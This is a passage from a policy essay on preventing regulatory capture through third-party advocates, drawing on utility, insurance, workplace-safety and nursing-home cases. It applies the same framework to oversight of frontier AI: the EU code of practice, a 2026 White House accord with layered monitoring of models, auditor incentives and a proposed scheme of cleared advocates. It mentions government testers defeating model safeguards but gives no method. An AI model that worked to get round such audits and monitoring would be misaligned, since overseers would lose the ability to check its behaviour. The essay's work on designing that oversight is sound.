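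States that create advocates may also favor consumers in other ways. To deal with this, Fremeth and colleagues used whether a state had an ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict whether it would have an advocate. This raised the estimated effect on returns from 0.45 to 0.83 percentage points. But they chose the ombudsman because it may indicate strong concern for consumers, which could influence utility commissioners even without an advocate. The larger estimate therefore deserves less confidence than the smaller one.

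These offices are less contestable than the groups Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. The governor appoints the head in 15 states, the attorney general in seven, and someone else, such as a legislative committee, in 11. Private consumer groups can ask to join a rate case, but the commission has some discretion to refuse.

Politics also influences which states have an advocate. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create an advocate's office when they were less sure of reelection. The effect was especially strong for offices that represented only households. Politicians apparently used the offices to protect their supporters in case the other party took power. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its office.

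A right to take part in regulation is less useful without a public office to exercise it. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), a policy brief from the Ivey business school, reports that large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation before Ontario's energy regulator.

### Consumer representatives in insurance

US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which funds consumer representatives to attend its meetings. Legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's collection, *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, studies such programs as a way to prevent capture.

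Schwarcz (2011) told the US Senate that the association's work on helping consumers compare policies ranged "from preliminary to inadequate." The association had only recently begun this work for home and car insurance, after years of pressure from consumers. It had also refused to publish data on how insurers treat their customers and on where property insurance was available and affordable. A seat at its meetings evidently did not let advocates obtain the data they needed to challenge insurers.

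The association's money could also affect what the representatives ask for. At a 2010 meeting, a representative it funded told the commissioners that she preferred state regulation to a federal takeover because consumers can talk to state regulators, according to *Consumer Advocates Support State Regulation; More Transparency* (2010). Her reason is plausible, and she and another advocate also asked for more transparency, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether she would have said the same without the funding.

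### Unions and workplace safety

*Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), another review of the book, notes that US law requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to respond when workers request an inspection in writing. Unions help workers use this right. David Weil's 1991 article *Enforcing OSHA* found that unionized factories were more likely than comparable nonunion ones to receive inspections, and that they faced closer scrutiny and higher penalties.

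More enforcement does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Scholz compared 34 states and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and workers may complain more because enforcement is already failing. A right to complain is also much weaker than a seat in negotiations. Scholz suggested that workers with no regular say will press for the strictest enforcement whenever they get a chance, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's theory predicts.

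Joseph Rees studied an OSHA experiment from the early 1980s that came closer to tripartism. Committees of managers and workers took over much of the routine inspection at selected construction sites. The program's designers thought that enforcing OSHA's rules could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of injuries that led to lost working time, so a committee that fixed hazards the rules did not cover could do better than an inspector. Most problems were easy to solve, and the committees usually agreed without consulting the rules. When they disagreed, managers accepted only the changes that the rules required, and some announced their own reading of the rules without giving reasons.

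Worker representatives in these cases were more often too weak than too zealous, and evidence from Australia is similar. Victoria had 14,000 worker safety representatives and only 200 government inspectors, so the representatives could see far more. But research by Kit Carson and Cathy Henenberg led Ayres and Braithwaite to doubt that most representatives would take enforcement action against their own employer. An employee who prosecutes the boss still has to work there afterward, so a salaried union lawyer may be better placed to do it.

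### Nursing homes

Ayres and Braithwaite chose nursing homes as the hardest test of their idea, because few people have less power than the residents. At the time, staff physically restrained 38 percent of residents in US homes, and many residents were afraid to complain. They proposed that residents elect a council that could question inspectors, help negotiate improvements and take legal action, with lawyers paid by the state. Residents also have information that an inspector who visits once a year lacks, such as whether a home that promised hot food serves it every day.

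The book proposed this plan but reported no results. In their 1992 article *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied capture among Australian nursing home inspectors and distinguished three forms of it: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the particular problems of a home, and lacking toughness. The distinction supports the book's claim that a regulator can sympathize with a firm and still punish it for cheating, but it is not evidence that residents' councils make inspectors tougher.

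Evidence is also limited for responsive regulation, the wider theory by Ayres and Braithwaite that includes tripartism. Under this approach, regulators start with persuasion and escalate to penalties if it fails. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020), part of a literature review, says critics can fairly claim that almost 30 years of research had produced no clear evidence that the approach works better than the alternatives. Braithwaite lists several publications as evidence that it does, including a 2016 review of what deters corporate crime. But evidence that escalating penalties deter crime would not show that including a third party prevents capture.

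### Finance Watch

After the 2008 financial crisis, members of the European Parliament who worked on banking rules complained that they heard from the financial industry far more than from anyone else. Their appeal led to the creation of Finance Watch in 2011 as a counterweight to the industry's lobbying. The European Union has helped fund it, and a 2017 law provided up to €6 million over four years for Finance Watch and another group, Better Finance.

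Finance Watch publishes research and advises legislators, but it has no right to see supervisors' confidential files, join their negotiations with a bank or prosecute a bank. Public money can keep such a group in the debate while a law is being written, but once the law is in force, a bank and its supervisor can still reach an agreement that the group never hears about.

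## How outside groups could take part in overseeing frontier AI

A worker representative can see a factory's hazards in person, but much of the evidence about a frontier model's dangers comes from tests that its developer ran and may not have published. Tripartism suggests judging any scheme for overseeing such models by whether someone independent of both the government and the developer sees the evidence, takes part in the negotiation, and has power to act. Two schemes were in place by December 2026, a European code of practice and a White House accord, and neither gave an advocacy group all three.

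### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can meet those duties. The Act let the Commission's AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to participate in writing the code, but said only that civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process."

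Nearly 1,000 participants signed up to help draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts. Any participant could comment in writing and attend large online meetings, but the chairs also held separate workshops with model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave big technology companies privileged access. The AI Office had explained that the code was aimed mainly at providers, and promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants.

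The Office had a reasonable argument, since a company knows best what it can comply with. But a company in a small workshop can answer objections immediately, while anyone who submits a written comment competes with hundreds of others for attention.

Both sides disliked some of the changes between drafts. Early versions listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of optional considerations, and civil society groups objected. The final code requires providers to always assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which restored part of what the groups had lost. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Outsiders can't tell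 how much the workshops influenced these changes, because the chairs may have had their own reasons for them.

Companies that sign the code send their safety reports to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. But the Act lets a company that builds products on a model file a complaint about the provider, and it lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The panel is the closest thing to tripartism in the European system, but its members do not represent any group, and the Commission decides whether to act on an alert.

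### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

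1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports

The accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

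No advocacy group has a role in any of the four layers. The companies choose the auditors, who report to the companies' boards. The December dates came from a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. A nonprofit testing organization could win an auditing contract, but it would then work for the developer.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who might sit on it. The same article reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift is a reason to want an overseer independent of both the government and the companies, though it does not prove that OpenAI received a favor.

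Advocates were promised a little more access in 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included sharing information about managing risks with civil society, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the administration had not published the framework behind what he calls its de facto licensing system for AI models, and that it was unclear who had access to it. Outside groups that cannot read the framework cannot check whether anyone is following it.

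The accord also does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does allow two companies to keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

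### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

Several proposals would give such audits a legal basis. The state would decide what outcomes it wants and license private bodies, known as independent verification organizations, to certify that developers achieve them. Ball (2025) proposed an optional version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, under which a developer that submits to one of these bodies would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball wanted several bodies to compete on cost and technical standards, because he doubted that a central regulator could adapt fast enough.

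Fathom, a think tank that turned this idea into model legislation, expects developers to have further reasons to take part. Its vice president Shana Mansbach said at a panel summarized in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) that a certified company would know better what the law requires, could get insurance more easily, and could show buyers a seal of approval.

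States have begun to consider the model. Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that would have given companies stronger legal protection failed. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.

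AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies the flaw these plans share, which is that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Suppose an auditor discovers a serious fault. Let V be the future profit from keeping the client, q the chance that an honest report loses the client, L the auditor's loss if someone later discovers that it hid the fault, and d the chance of that discovery. An auditor that cares only about money hides the fault if

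q × V > d × L

With V at $10 million, q at 50 percent, L at $30 million and d at 10 percent, reporting a fault costs the auditor $5 million on average and concealing it costs $3 million, so the auditor conceals it. If a public agency assigned the auditors, q would fall to nearly zero and the auditor would report the fault. Rechecking a third of all audits would also lead the auditor to report it, because concealing it would then cost about $10 million on average.

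Experience in other industries supports this reasoning. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audit systems in nine industries and drew on research about auditors' incentives. They write that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that the company will choose them again. Auditors appointed by a public body who want another appointment have a reason to do good work.

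In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to test a different way of auditing factories. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of changing only who pays.

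### Insurers as overseers

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the resulting accident. It can also charge a reckless developer more or refuse coverage. An insurer is therefore a self-interested guardian, like the car rental companies in Ayres and Braithwaite's example.

An insurer's interest matches the public's only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage, and a precaution would cut its yearly chance from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $50 million a year to society. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the precaution is worth only $1 million a year to the insurer, which has little reason to insist on it if it costs more than that. The insurer also has no stake in harms that never lead to a successful claim, such as a slow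 loss of jobs or of public trust.

Insurers may not want to cover AI at all. At the panel, Mansbach said they were refusing to cover products that use it. A strict insurance mandate could then block every release, including harmless ones, unless the government agreed to pay for the largest losses. That guarantee would bring insurers into the market but give them less reason to be careful.

### Auditing with deep access

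*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed plan for obtaining evidence. Auditors would have secure access to model internals, training processes and records of company decisions, and would interview staff. They would examine the whole company because a model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second involves more confidential information and is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An audit in 2027 could therefore catch many errors but could not rule out a determined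 cover-up.

To address the payment problem, the plan would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Several of its authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing, but the safeguards would also restrict those organizations.

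The full reports would go to executives and boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or an edited version. This protects secrets, but an advocacy group would have to trust that nothing important had been left out.

### Why a paid auditor is not the third party

Changing who pays auditors would make them more honest, but it would not make them advocates. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, while an advocacy group can argue that the standard is too weak, that the regulator should not have granted an exception, or that the company should delay a release until it has fixed a fault. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the third party to watch the regulator as well as the firm. An auditor who reports to the regulator and depends on it for a license would find it hard to accuse the regulator of leniency.

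The table applies the three questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Outsiders in the negotiation | Outsiders' power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases | Groups could comment on drafts; providers also had workshops | Complaints and alerts, but the Commission decides |
| White House accord | Auditor that the developer hires | None | None |
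| Licensed verifiers | Verifier that the developer usually hires | None for advocates | Verifier can refuse a certificate |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, as far as it insists | Insurer negotiates terms for itself | Insurer can refuse cover |
| Deep-access auditing | Auditor; sometimes the regulator | None for advocates | Auditor can report a fault |

*Public vs Private Bodies* notes that publicly appointed auditors could include academic or civil society groups, which would give a few advocates direct access to evidence. Another 2026 proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would put independent examiners inside developers, an arrangement modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners employed by the government would not depend on the company for money, but they would be part of the state.

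Laws outside frontier AI offer better precedents for giving advocates formal rights. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers, including some at nonprofit organizations, obtain internal data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks. In Britain, the government can designate consumer groups, such as Which?, to file a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition regulator must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. A law for frontier AI could combine the two by giving approved outside groups access to developers' internal data and the right to a public reply from a regulator when they file a complaint.

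### Secrets, scarce skills and divided advocates

Tripartism would let every member of the chosen group see what the regulator sees. That is workable for a factory's record of broken machine guards, but it would be reckless for a test result that shows how a model helped someone design a pathogen, or for a technique that defeats a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few people, on site and under strict confidentiality, or having AI systems summarize it. Either method would also protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder for the group's members to check on their representatives.

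Few people can interpret the evidence. Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing of advanced AI might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. Testing has also become slower. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told the panel that in early 2025 British government testers could defeat a new model's safeguards within minutes, while the latest models took them seven to ten hours. This is good for safety, but a small group with one engineer may now find nothing in the time it has. Volunteers who cannot run such tests can still ask a company why it skipped one.

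Advocates also disagree about which harms matter most, as the dispute over discrimination in the European code showed. An organization worried about biological weapons might trade away a child safety rule for better security, and one that works on discrimination might do the reverse. If only one group has a seat, the government effectively decides whose concerns count when it picks that group. Several seats would avoid this, but the groups may then spend their time arguing with each other, which would suit a developer that wants no change.

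Staff move easily between the organizations involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, one to the California agency that receives reports of AI incidents, and two to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work. The adviser who went to OpenAI was Dean Ball, who had proposed the private verifiers.

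These moves help each side understand the others, and none of them is evidence of a corrupt bargain. But a representative who hopes to work for a developer next year may avoid antagonizing it. Long waiting periods reduce this risk but discourage good candidates, because few other employers need the same skills.

### Cleared representatives with a right to a reply

One workable design would add advocates to a system of licensed auditors. Congress would create the system, and an agency would assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. Three public-interest groups would hold seats for staggered four-year terms. One seat would be for groups concerned with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, one for groups concerned with consumers, children and discrimination, and one for organizations of workers. Groups could compete for each seat when its term ended.

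Each group would nominate four representatives, who would need a security clearance. They would have three rights:

- **Evidence.** They could read the full audit reports in a secure room and question the auditors.
- **Negotiation.** They could attend the meetings at which the agency and a developer settle what the developer must fix.
- **Action.** They could file a written objection, and the agency would have to answer it with reasons within 20 working days, or before the model's release if that came sooner.

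The agency would publish each objection and its reply, with the dangerous or secret parts removed. If the agency did not reply, or ignored the evidence in its reply, the group that objected could ask a court to order a proper answer. The judge could read the secret parts in private.

This is weaker than the right to prosecute that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, partly for legal reasons. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that Congress cannot let people sue over the government's failure to follow the law unless they have suffered a concrete injury themselves. A group would have trouble showing such an injury from a model that had not yet harmed anyone. The group may have a better case if the agency withholds information that a statute entitles the group to, since the court accepted that kind of injury in *FEC v. Akins* (1998).

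The direct costs would be modest. These figures are invented, but they give an idea of the scale:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 12 representatives at $350,000 each, including overheads | $4.2 million |
| Clearances and secure reading rooms | $2.0 million |
| A fund for the groups' own tests | $3.0 million |
| Agency staff to answer objections | $1.5 million |
| Total | $10.7 million |

Five developers could cover this by paying about $2.1 million each. If a serious accident would cost $1 billion, the scheme would have to lower the yearly chance of such an accident by about 1.1 percentage points to repay its direct costs.

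Delaying releases could cost much more. If objections held up one release a year by ten days, and each day was worth $5 million to the developer and its customers, the total cost would rise to about $61 million. To justify that, the scheme would have to lower the chance of an accident by about 6 percentage points. The representatives should therefore see the evidence while the auditors are still working, and a late objection should stop a release only if the agency finds it serious.

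The design would also put 12 more people in a position to leak secrets. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would rise by a little over 1 percentage point. Security clearances reduce that risk but give the government a way to exclude its critics. A rejected nominee should therefore receive written reasons and be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. The group should also be able to nominate a replacement so that its seat does not stay empty.

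A harder problem arises when a representative reads something alarming, objects, and receives a reasoned reply that seems badly wrong. The public version may omit the facts that would show why it seems wrong. The law could let representatives take the full record to the agency's inspector general and to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. If those officials do nothing, the representative will have to keep the information secret or break the law by disclosing it.
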